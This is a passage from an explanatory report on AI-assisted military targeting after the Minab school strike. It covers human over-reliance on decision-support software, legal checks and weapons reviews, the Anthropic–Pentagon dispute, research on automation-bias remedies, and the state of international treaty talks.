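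Lawsuits in the attacking state's own courts occasionally succeed. In 2022 a court in The Hague held the Netherlands liable for bombing a walled compound in Afghanistan in 2007, because the state had not adequately explained why it considered the compound a military target. Under that reasoning, a state could lose a similar case if its army had kept no record of why its software recommended a building, or of what its staff checked.

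## Which checks keep human judgement effective?

A check on AI-assisted decisions works best when the person checking has information, time or authority that the software's user lacks. Armed forces already have weapons reviewers, lawyers and inspectors, but they often see only the targeting system's output. Experiments outside the military support a few remedies, such as making people decide before they see the AI's answer. Others, including limits on the pace of decisions, are still only proposals.

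### Weapons reviews

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Few states have disclosed that they do this systematically. The United States is not bound by the article but has reviewed its weapons under its own policy since the 1970s.

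Software that recommends targets is harder to classify than a missile, which clearly needs a review. It is reasonable to treat the software as part of a means or method of warfare if it helps determine whom a force attacks. Otherwise a state could review the missile but never examine how the people it kills are chosen. However, the software injures nobody by itself, so a state can call it an office tool, like a map. Article 36 does not define "means" or "method of warfare", and each state decides for itself what to review.

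Unlike a rifle, software can also change after it is approved. A detector retrained on new footage may get worse at recognising buildings it used to identify correctly. Human Rights Watch notes that simulations and field tests give only a partial picture of how an AI system behaves, and that data from one war may be unsuitable for testing a system in another. A useful review would therefore approve software for a stated purpose, such as finding vehicles in open country, and the approval would lapse when the model, its data or its purpose changed. Over-dependence makes this harder to enforce, because reviewers will find it very difficult to withdraw approval from software their headquarters can no longer work without.

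### Lawyers and inspectors

Article 82 of the Protocol requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders. Albergotti reports that military lawyers scrutinise Central Command's target list. Albergotti's sources said the Minab building would have been taken off the list if anyone had identified it as a school. A lawyer who can open a recent image and ask how old the record is might catch such a mistake, but one who sees only a summary probably would not.

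Lawyers also need to be free to object. In February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed the top lawyers of the Army and Air Force, saying he did not want "roadblocks" to the president's orders. The removals had nothing to do with AI, and they could weaken legal advice even in a headquarters that doesn't use it.

Inspectors investigate after the harm is done, but they can see evidence that outsiders cannot. In August 2021, a US strike in Kabul killed 10 civilians, seven of them children, after staff mistook an aid worker for a bomber. The Air Force's inspector general, Sami Said, found that staff had interpreted what they saw to fit that belief, and that a child was visible on video two minutes before the launch. He recommended new procedures against confirmation bias. Lawfare cites the strike in arguing that the fault lies in Pentagon practice and not in the presence of AI.

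Said could watch the footage and question the people who had watched it live. After an AI-assisted strike, an inspector would also need the software's records. If nobody saved those records, the inspector can interview the analyst but cannot test whether its output misled her.

### The double black box

The legal scholar Ashley Deeks calls this combination of problems a "double black box" in her 2025 book of that name. The inner box is the AI system, whose reasoning even its users may not understand, and the outer box is the secrecy of the military and intelligence agencies that use it.

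Secrecy keeps many of the people best able to examine military AI from getting access to it, and the software's opacity limits what people with access can explain. Suppose a senator with a security clearance asks why the army struck a certain house. She learns that a model gave the house a score of 91 out of 100, but neither she nor the officer briefing her can say what produced the score. A university researcher might be able to find out by testing the model on thousands of altered images, but he has no clearance and cannot get the model.

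Secret decisions were hard to oversee before AI, and human reasoning can be opaque too. But an overseer can ask an analyst what she saw and what would have changed her mind. If she merely approved an AI's recommendation, she may have no reasoning of her own to explain.

### Congress and the press

Congress controls the Pentagon's budget and can demand secret briefings, but it has to know what to ask. Early in the Iran war, senior members of the House Armed Services Committee lacked a clear understanding of how US forces were using AI, according to NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*. The chairman, Mike Rogers, said, "My plate is full already, I'm not looking for detail like that."

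The 16 September 2026 hearing on AI targeting took place before a different body, a bipartisan House human rights commission that cannot approve legislation. The official notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses: Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA, Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, Anna Mysyshyn and Joseph Chapa. Oliverio reported that they warned human approval may not be enough to ensure control. No witness represented the Pentagon or Palantir, so members could not question anyone responsible for what Maven had displayed about the Minab school.

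Several bills would go further. In July two Democrats and a Republican introduced the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, which would require people to make the final decision when US forces use lethal force, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). This rule would do little about over-dependence, since an analyst who approves targets without checking them already satisfies it. The House committee's version of the 2027 defence bill addresses the problem more directly by telling the Pentagon to extend its directive on autonomous weapons to mission planning, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* explains. A Senate panel has also approved rules on military AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (July 2026).

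Journalists have revealed most of what the public knows about Minab. AP (2026) released its own reconstruction in July, when the Pentagon had not yet published its findings. Reporters can learn a lot about a building from satellite images and witnesses, but they can't see what an analyst saw on screen.

### US policy in 2026

The Pentagon's main rule is Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not specify what level is appropriate. Senior officials must also approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive covers weapon systems, so it mostly does not apply to software that only recommends targets.

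This rule is probably still in force, although there has been some confusion about it. In March, Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) said that a Pentagon memo in January had "apparently removed" the requirement for human judgement. But an advocacy group's letter to Congress, ARI's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), still quoted it as the department's policy in June, and the House committee wants to expand the directive. The letter adds that federal law does not clearly stop AI-enabled weapons from selecting and killing people without real human control. The Pentagon can also change its own directive without a vote in Congress.

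The January memo set out a strategy to make the armed forces "AI-first", on the grounds that moving too slowly is more dangerous than using imperfect AI. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes two of its main measures. A new board can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements that are not set by statute, and the department must adopt the most advanced new models within 30 days of their release. A presidential memorandum in June repeated the deadline. It also called for reliable and controllable AI, but named no office to ensure this and directed no money to the work.

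In May the Pentagon raised the number of AI suppliers cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight. If only four of them each released a model every three months, the department would have 16 models to evaluate in a year, with 30 days for each. Kane and Chaudhry do not oppose military AI, and think many of the barriers the Pentagon removed should have gone long ago. But they argue that rushed evaluation will defeat the strategy's purpose, because soldiers bypass tools they have learned not to trust.

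### The dispute with Anthropic

A supplier can also act as a check by refusing to allow certain uses of its software. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It later sought assurances that the department would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic argued that today's models were too unreliable to select and attack targets without a person, and that mass surveillance of Americans threatened their liberties. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes. Its officials said that existing law set the limits and that a private company should not have a veto over military operations.

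On 27 February Hegseth ordered the department to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and the department soon signed a deal with OpenAI that allowed "any lawful use". According to a Wall Street Journal report that NOTUS cites, US forces relied on Claude enough that they still used it to plan strikes on Iran after officials announced the ban.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two legal designations. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco found one of them unlawful. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The ruling leaves in place restrictions on the military's use of Claude and on contractors' use of it for Pentagon work. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering a further appeal.

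The Pentagon's objection to a company's veto is partly reasonable, since voters cannot remove a company's directors and commanders need to know that their tools will work. Anthropic's limits would not have prevented the over-dependence alleged at Minab, because they concerned weapons that act without a person, and people approved Maven's targets. With eight cleared suppliers, the Pentagon now depends less on any one company, so one company's refusal will constrain it less.

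### How Britain compares

Britain has accepted more of the relevant law than the United States. It is a party to Additional Protocol I, so Article 36 requires it to review whether new weapons, means and methods of warfare are lawful, and military lawyers carry out these reviews. A 2024 Ministry of Defence policy on dependable AI also requires defence organisations to make a senior person responsible for their use of AI.

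The British Army, however, faces much the same pressure for speed. Its ASGARD system finds targets and passes them to weapons. Human Rights Watch reports that the Ministry of Defence signed the contract in January 2025 and had a prototype in a NATO exercise in Estonia about four months later. According to the army, ASGARD cuts targeting from hours or days to minutes and doubles lethality. People still approve the attacks, though officials have reportedly not ruled out more autonomy. The ministry does not publish its weapons reviews, so outsiders cannot tell whether the lawyers examined ASGARD's recommendations as well as the weapons it directs.

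### More AI after Minab

Central Command responded to the Minab strike partly by adding more AI. It worked with Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office to make dozens of changes to the Maven platform, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises reporting by Bloomberg. Maven can now help analysts determine whether a building is civilian, as well as re-examine old intelligence. Central Command also added more public information about civilian activity and strengthened the procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. It had already lost most of its civilian-harm team when it made these changes, and *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) presents the software as a substitute for the staff.

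Whether the new functions are an independent check depends on the data they use. In March, Defense One (2026) described Maven as combining public information with databases from the Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs the main target database. A second program that uses the same database will repeat any errors in it, even if the program's code is completely different.

Suppose a list of 1,000 targets contains 20 civilian buildings. Fifteen are there because of outdated records and five because a detector misread an image.

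| Second check | Old records caught | Misread images caught | Civilian buildings left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different model reading the same records and images | 0 of 15 | 3 of 5 | 17 |
| A model comparing the list with new images and public maps | 12 of 15 | 4 of 5 | 4 |

The public information is therefore probably the most valuable of Central Command's technical changes. A person still has to act on what the software finds, because Maven cannot correct the military's official databases. Unless someone corrects them, a building that one team removes from its list may return on the next one. No one corrected the Minab school's entry after the 2019 note about it.

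Human sources can also seem more independent than they are. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, recalls leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, they hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. The intercepts may have influenced how the snipers and gunners interpreted what they saw, though Ramos does not say so. He thinks AI that flagged contradictions might have helped him, but he opposes letting it make the decision.

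### Remedies with experimental support

*To Trust or to Think?* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested several ways of making people think before accepting AI advice, including having them answer before they saw it. In an experiment with 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals, these methods reduced over-reliance more than explaining the advice did. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. A ministry that judges its software by staff ratings could therefore remove the safeguard.

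Deciding first can also make people less likely to accept correct AI advice. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. Deciding first does not fully remove automation bias either, since some of the West Point cadets did so and still followed wrong AI advice.

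**Planted errors.** People miss things more often when those things are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, a task resembling baggage screening. Participants missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did. Analysts checking an accurate detector face the same problem, because its errors are rare. Airports deal with this partly by inserting fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags, which keeps screeners alert and shows supervisors who is missing them.

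A targeting cell could do the same by labelling known clinics as weapons stores and counting how many its reviewers reject. If they caught 20 out of 50, their estimated detection rate would be 40 per cent, with a margin of error from roughly 28 to 54 per cent. A planted target might reach a weapon, so the test would have to run on a separate copy of the system or remove planted targets automatically before approval. No published trial shows how well this works in targeting.

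**Training and a second reviewer.** *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) compared people working alone with crews of two in a simulated flight task. The crews were just as likely to follow wrong automated advice and to miss problems the automation had not flagged. Training about automation bias reduced the first kind of mistake but not the second. An army that adds a second signature or a short course on automation bias may therefore miss as many unflagged problems as before, which is the kind of error alleged at Minab.

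**Audits of past decisions.** An audit works best if the auditor collects new evidence. For *The Civilian Casualty Files* (2021), the New York Times reporter Azmat Khan examined more than 1,300 Pentagon assessments of alleged civilian harm, mostly from the war against the Islamic State, and visited many of the sites. By the Pentagon's count, misidentified targets accounted for 4 per cent of the cases in which it accepted that civilians had died. Among the cases whose sites she visited, Khan found that misidentification was a major factor in 17 per cent. The two groups of cases were not the same, so the gap does not precisely measure what the Pentagon missed, but it suggests that a force that audits itself using only its own video will underestimate how often it attacks the wrong people.

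### Limits on pace, and logs

Much less evidence supports limiting how many targets one person may review in an hour. Reviewers need time to check a target, but laboratory results on time pressure are mixed, and a bored analyst may use the extra minutes badly. Commanders could vary the limit by target, allowing seconds for an incoming rocket and requiring a recent image and a named reviewer for a fixed building. Nobody has published a test of such a rule in a real headquarters.

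Logging is another proposal that remains largely unproven. A log of what the software recommended, what the analyst opened and how long she spent on it would help inspectors and courts, but it would not make her more careful unless someone read it. Time on screen is easy to misread, since an analyst can leave an image open for two minutes without looking at it. Logs are more useful when supervisors also plant errors, because they can then check whether analysts who spend longer catch more of them.

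### Should armed forces stop using AI for targeting?

Human Rights Watch wants an immediate moratorium on basing targeting decisions on any AI system, including language models. Before the moratorium could end, states would have to exclude unreliable data and data gathered in breach of human rights, keep the speed and scale of operations within what users can mentally handle, and ensure that decisions are informed. The systems would also have to be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. In the meantime, states would have to disclose how they use AI in attacks and how it affects civilians.

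These conditions address the right problem, but there is no agreed way to test whether some of them have been met. If "explainable" means that engineers can trace why a large model gave a particular answer, the moratorium could last indefinitely. It is also unclear when AI becomes the "basis" for a decision, for example if a detector leads an analyst to a truck that she then identifies from other evidence.

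Military leaders object that an enemy would not slow down too. "We absolutely have to stay ahead," Hegseth told senators in April, citing the advantage AI gives in targeting and other areas (Good Morning America, 2026). The usual argument, as KTVZ describes it, is that the side that observes, decides and acts fastest has the advantage. In a Palantir video quoted by KTVZ, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said Maven had replaced work spread over eight or nine systems. Going back to those systems could bring back copying errors and take up time analysts might spend checking. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is whether AI supports an attack or controls it. On that view, militaries do not need to halt decision support, but the distinction does not help if people approve whatever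 the software recommends.

The argument for speed is much weaker for fixed buildings than for launchers about to fire. Feldstein said in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Iran was still attacking US forces in late November, almost nine months after the opening strikes. This makes the military benefit of striking so many targets so quickly less certain, though it does not show that slower targeting would have worked better.

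A narrower rule might address both sides' main concerns. *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary by Brian Hudson, notes that nothing requires the Pentagon to pause, commission an independent audit and account publicly after grave civilian harm. The pause could apply to only some targets. After Minab, Central Command could have suspended strikes on fixed sites with old files until someone had checked each file against a recent image, while continuing to attack launchers that threatened its forces.

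## Is reliance on AI changing the legal rules themselves?

Reliance on AI does not seem to have changed any rule of international law. Governments accused of unlawful AI-assisted strikes have denied the facts or called them mistakes, and none has publicly claimed a right to check targets less carefully. But armed forces may be settling for less human checking, and a word such as "feasible" can come to require less without any change to the treaty text. Diplomats have discussed new rules for more than a decade, but the treaty most of them want would cover autonomous weapons and probably not software that recommends targets to people.

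### Breaking a rule and changing it

In *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism*, Pearson presents military AI with little human oversight as the latest test of the rules-based international order. States can fail that test without changing the rules, because a state that denies breaking a rule still accepts that the rule exists.

The International Court of Justice reasoned similarly in the 1986 Nicaragua case. It held that when a state defends apparently unlawful conduct by appealing to an exception within the rule, this tends "to confirm rather than to weaken the rule", even if the defence fails. The United States had relied on self-defence, an accepted exception, so the judges did not treat its actions as evidence of a new right to intervene. They added that a claim to a new exception could help to change customary law if other states shared it.

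A government that lies about a strike may do less damage to the rule than one that admits the strike and claims a right to carry it out.

### Four routes to a different rule

| Route | Earlier example | What it would look like with AI |
|---|---|---|
| New practice that states accept as law | The United States claimed the resources of its continental shelf in 1945, other states made similar claims, and a 1958 treaty recognised the right | States openly attack on an AI recommendation alone, and others agree that this is lawful |
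| Later practice that reinterprets a treaty | The UN Charter requires the "concurring votes" of the Security Council's permanent members, but states have long treated an abstention as no obstacle | Parties to Additional Protocol I come to agree that approving a ranked list counts as verifying a target |
| Silence by other states | Britain did not protest for over 60 years against the way Norway drew its fishing limits, and lost its case in 1951 | States learn how little checking a force does, have reason to object, and say nothing |
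| Drift in a flexible standard | Drones made it feasible to watch a building before attacking it | Thirty seconds of review becomes what people expect of a "reasonable" commander |

Secrecy makes the first three routes difficult. Conduct can shape customary law only if other states know about it, and the International Law Commission concluded in 2018 that silence counts as acceptance only when states were able to react and the circumstances called for it. Silence about a targeting procedure that other governments have never heard of therefore doesn't count. The second route also depends on agreement among the treaty's parties, so the United States and Israel, which are not parties to Additional Protocol I, cannot reinterpret it through their own practice, though they can influence custom.

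The legal standard for checking targets can loosen without any state announcing a change. Suppose an army spends an hour checking each fixed target in one war, ten minutes in the next and one minute in a third. Each time, its lawyers say that this was all that was practical in the circumstances. The army has never claimed an exemption, but its commanders now do a sixtieth of the checking. A court could still reject the excuse if the army itself created the shortage of time. But few such cases reach a court, and in the meantime officers learn the standard from their colleagues.

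### What governments said after the 2026 cases

President Trump and Defense Secretary Hegseth between them blamed Iran for the Minab strike, accused it of launching attacks from schools and called the strike a mistake. These answers are hard to reconcile factually, but they all rest on the legal assumption that attackers may not deliberately strike a school in ordinary use. When Israel denied the allegations about Lavender, it likewise assumed that analysts, not software, should identify targets. By the Nicaragua judgment's reasoning, all these statements support the existing rules.

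The Pentagon would not comment on the AI-assisted report that nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship, so that episode is weak evidence of whether the legal rules are changing. The extra checks Central Command added after Minab are also weak evidence, because it may have thought the law required them or may simply have wanted to avoid another disaster.

Other governments raised concerns at UN talks in June. According to Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, experts there described the use of Maven in Iran. Many participants warned that faster decisions leave less time for informed human judgement, and some feared that these tools could undermine compliance with humanitarian law. General concerns are weaker evidence of objection than a formal protest about a particular strike, but they make it hard to argue that other states have accepted the practice.

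The Nicaragua reasoning offers less protection against the gradual weakening of a rule. A government could say that it took every feasible precaution and that the enemy's speed left it only seconds. Because that argument appeals to the rule's own wording, it would confirm the duty while reducing what the duty requires. The Pentagon's January strategy is a policy and makes no legal claim, but it treats slowness as a greater danger than imperfect AI and could easily supply that argument. None of the American statements about Minab specified how much checking would have been enough. If the unpublished inquiry does, its answer could matter more to the law than the president's statements.

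### Bode's argument about everyday practice

Bode argues that armed forces lowered the standard of human control long before diplomats began to debate it. In the 1960s, navies faced low-flying missiles that they thought human crews were too slow to stop, so engineers automated more of the tracking and targeting. Operators began to supervise the weapon rather than control it, and had little to do for long periods before they suddenly had to make a decision. By one estimate, 89 states now operate air-defence systems of some kind.

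Later weapons reduced human control in other ways. At least 15 armed forces have loitering munitions, and the anti-personnel models Bode examined can fly for between 15 minutes and six hours, with ranges of 5 to 50 kilometres. The person who launches one may not know exactly where it will strike. Most manufacturers say a human stays involved, but many of the weapons seem able to attack without one. Decision-support systems then brought software into earlier stages of targeting, where it performs part of the analysis alongside people. In Bode's view, states built up the resulting standard through decades of designing and using these systems, without anyone choosing it, until reduced control seemed appropriate.

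Her argument is most convincing for air defence, where states have objected to accidents but seldom to how the systems are operated. After Iran shot down a Ukrainian airliner in 2020, killing 176 people, four governments brought a case against Iran at the International Court of Justice over the downing. The case did not address how much time an operator should have to decide whether to fire.

It is less clear that the standard applies to fixed targets, where waiting does not put a ship at risk. Bode also infers what states consider appropriate from what they build and use, but some officials may see these arrangements as unavoidable risks without approving of them.

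Her main remedy is for states to specify what the human is there to do, such as catch errors, stop the system in an emergency, slow the decision down or make sure that someone is accountable. A person who is meant to catch errors needs time and independent information, while a name on a form might be enough to show who was accountable. A military that doesn't specify the purpose can point to that name and say that a human was in control.

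### New words for old duties

Changes in vocabulary can also lower a standard. Kgomosotho (2025), in *New and Emerging Terminologies in Ethical AI Principles*, warns against the phrase "unintended engagements". The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons applies it to force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including collateral damage beyond what the law of war allows. The directive aims to make such events less likely, but Kgomosotho objects that humanitarian law prohibits indiscriminate attacks outright, so a policy of only minimising them suggests that some are acceptable.

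Kgomosotho goes too far in treating nearly all unintended engagements as indiscriminate attacks. Under Article 51 of Additional Protocol I, an attack is indiscriminate if, for example, the attacker does not direct it at a specific military objective or uses a weapon that cannot be directed at one. An attacker who checks a building carefully and honestly mistakes it for a barracks has, as far as they know, directed the attack at a specific military objective. The law also already uses the verb "minimise", since Article 57 requires attackers to minimise incidental harm to civilians.

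The warning is stronger for the other half of the definition, excessive civilian harm, which is unlawful if the attacker expected it, whatever the attacker hoped for. A phrase that covers both honest mistakes and disproportionate attacks makes both sound like engineering faults and distracts from whether the attacker took feasible care. Kgomosotho makes a similar point about "bias mitigation". Human rights treaties oblige states to eliminate discrimination, whereas an army that only has to mitigate bias could defend a discriminatory system by showing that it had become less discriminatory.

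New terms do not change the law by themselves. After the attacks of September 2001, some states began to speak of "pre-emptive self-defence" and later of "signature strikes", and governments still dispute both terms. But opponents of such a term have to keep objecting to it, which is harder when the term appears in a technical annex.

### The status of meaningful human control

Kgomosotho treats "meaningful human control" as an example of how states should handle a new term. Campaigners introduced the term, and diplomats then argued over it for years. Many states and UN bodies adopted it, while others sharply disagreed.

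Bode finds similar but differently worded commitments in several non-binding texts. The principles that a UN expert group agreed in 2019 refer to the quality of "human-machine interaction". The call to action from a 2023 summit in The Hague asks for "human oversight", and an American-led declaration of the same year says senior officials should oversee military AI "effectively and appropriately". Bode concludes that states have accepted human control as a soft norm, one they endorse without being legally bound by it, but have not agreed on what it requires. An army whose analysts approve targets with one tap could claim to satisfy all three texts.

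### Can a machine express what a state believes?

Lawyers look at official statements to find out what states believe customary law requires. Suppose 30 foreign ministries use the same language model to draft a submission to the UN on military AI, and 18 of them submit text saying that a trained operator's approval of an AI recommendation satisfies the duty to verify a target. A researcher would find 18 states in agreement, even though none of them may have discussed the question.

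Eighteen submissions drafted by one AI model would each formally count, because a legal position belongs to a state once an authorised official adopts it. Ministries copied allies' drafts long before AI. But the submissions may together carry no more weight than their single source, as the International Court of Justice said of press reports in the Nicaragua case. There would be better evidence of a state's legal view if its own lawyers had debated the position, the state had later repeated it and its army had acted on it.

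A model's output may favour the views of governments that publish the most about military law, many of which write in English. A small state that wanted stricter rules could use a model to draft a legal position and endorse the American view without noticing. Once it notices, it should correct the text quickly, since other governments may take its silence as agreement. No government seems to have disowned a legal position because software wrote it, so the problem is hypothetical for now.

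### The treaty talks on autonomous weapons

The main negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers and has 128 parties. The convention's group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons, which dates from 2016, decides by consensus, so any party can block a result. The group was due to finish a set of elements for a possible agreement in September 2026, according to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain*.

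The United States and Russia weakened the text that month, according to a Washington Post report cited in *AI Is Already 'Amplifying the Destruction' of War* (Gault, 2026). The experts were still working on elements that a later treaty might contain, although Gault describes the text as a treaty that the UN had tried to pass.

The convention's parties met again in Geneva from 16 November for a review conference, held about every five years. Secretary-General António Guterres asked them to move towards a binding agreement with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", as Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots'* (2026) reports. The parties did not agree to negotiate one. The legal news service Jurist reports that they gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to write an international instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be binding.

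Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward". The experts can now draft an instrument, whereas before they only had to produce elements for one. But a state that opposes binding rules could agree without giving anything up, because it can object again in 2028. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) calls the agreement watered down and attributes this to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

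Supporters could leave the convention and write a treaty elsewhere, as other governments did with anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Those treaties banned the weapons only for their members, and the United States, Russia and China joined neither. In October 2026, 163 states backed a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The vote shows wide political support, but the resolution is not binding, and some states that voted for it may not want a treaty.

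### Wider talks on military AI

Until recently, UN discussions of military AI were only about autonomous weapons, as UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, notes in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and Its Implications for International Peace* (2025). In December 2024, General Assembly resolution 79/239 widened the subject by asking the Secretary-General to collect views on military AI in general and write a report. A second resolution, 80/58, followed a year later and led to three days of talks in Geneva in June 2026 (Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta, *Human Rights in the Shadow of Military Exceptionalism*, 2026).

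Those talks covered targeting software and decision-support systems. Klare reports that participants considered options ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people, but reached no consensus. According to Just Security, most states wanted a permanent UN process, and many favoured a working group open to every member.

Two other efforts began outside the UN in 2023. The Netherlands started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which have met in The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña, Spain. The United States and China both endorsed the first summit's call to action, but China declined to endorse the second summit's text. In February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries at the third summit signed its principles, and neither the United States nor China did. Kenya will host the fourth summit in April 2027. The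 other effort is a US-led Political Declaration on military AI and autonomy. More than 50 states endorsed it, but Just Security reports that the United States has suspended its work on the declaration.

In October 2026 UNIDIR launched a forum on military AI for governments, companies and researchers. It is also writing "practical, voluntary guidelines" for industry, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, said its new centre on AI and security had received money from all five major nuclear powers. The guidelines could be useful because companies' design choices affect how easily a user can check an AI system's recommendation, but UNIDIR cannot enforce them.

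The Security Council held an open debate on technology and conflict on 24 November. A new informal expert group of the Council had first met six days earlier, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), Guterres told the Council that AI must not become "a convenient alibi to bypass accountability". His words carry political weight, but they do not themselves create customary international law because he does not speak for a state.

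### Where the main parties stand

The treaty's supporters argue that governments wrote the existing laws of war without automated targeting in mind. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a treaty at the review conference, and campaigners counted 98 states that either supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Many of the 98 may only have been open to negotiating, so firm support could be well below that number.

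The United States prefers voluntary norms. It voted for the General Assembly's 2024 resolution on military AI but against the 2025 one, arguing that settling AI's future at the UN would grossly violate national sovereignty. It then stayed away from the June talks. Just Security suggests that the strongest military powers in general have another motive: they have seen AI succeed on the battlefield and do not want to limit their own use of it.

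Russia says that existing humanitarian law already governs these weapons and that any new text must balance humanitarian concerns against national defence. It attended the June talks but opposed binding measures. It also wants decisions made by consensus with all the big powers taking part, and calls the REAIM process, which did not invite it, "destructive". The claim that existing law is enough has some merit, since the UN mission on Minab applied the ordinary duty to verify targets without needing a special rule on AI. But that duty sets no standard for how much checking is enough, and a new rule could set one.

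**China** publicly supports a binding instrument on autonomous weapons and a new UN process on military AI. At the Security Council, its ambassador, Fu Cong, opposed using technological advantage to violate other states' sovereignty (Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026)). According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, he also wanted AI to remain under human control at all times and said that shorter decision cycles called for restraint and enough time for diplomacy. A treaty may restrict China little, since in a 2022 paper it proposed banning only weapons with several extreme features, including being impossible to stop once started.

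**The International Committee of the Red Cross** wants to prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict others. Laurent Gisel, who heads its legal team on warfare, told Gault that people trust machines more when they are tired, stressed and short of time, as soldiers often are. He also wants specific limits on decision-support systems that in effect remove the human from an attack. After the review conference, the organisation said it regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate, and it repeated its call for binding rules that preserve meaningful human control.

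States can endorse human control and still oppose a treaty. At the November debate, India called for human oversight of AI in armed conflict, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India Calls for Human Oversight in AI Use During Armed Conflicts* (2026). In 2023, India was one of the few states to vote against the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons.

### What the talks leave out

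| Process | Does it cover decision-support systems? | Could it produce binding rules? | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert group on autonomous weapons | No | Yes, by consensus | Drafting in 2027 and 2028 |
| General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons | No | Not directly | 163 states in favour |
| General Assembly resolutions on military AI | Yes | Not directly | First talks held in June |
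| REAIM summits | Yes | No | Next summit in April 2027 |
| Political Declaration | Yes | No | Suspended by the United States |
| UNIDIR forum and industry guidelines | Yes | No | Launched in October |

The only process that could lead directly to a binding treaty does not cover the software used in most of the cases where people may have relied too heavily on AI. Even a complete ban on autonomous weapons would not have applied to the Minab strike.

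A treaty on autonomous weapons could still affect decision-support software through its definition of human control. If it defined a weapon as under human control whenever a person approves the attack, an army could cite that definition to defend approvals that take two seconds. If it required the person to have enough time and information to refuse, critics could argue that the same standard should apply when software only recommends the target. A carelessly drafted treaty could therefore ban fully autonomous weapons while making cursory approval easier to defend in all other cases.
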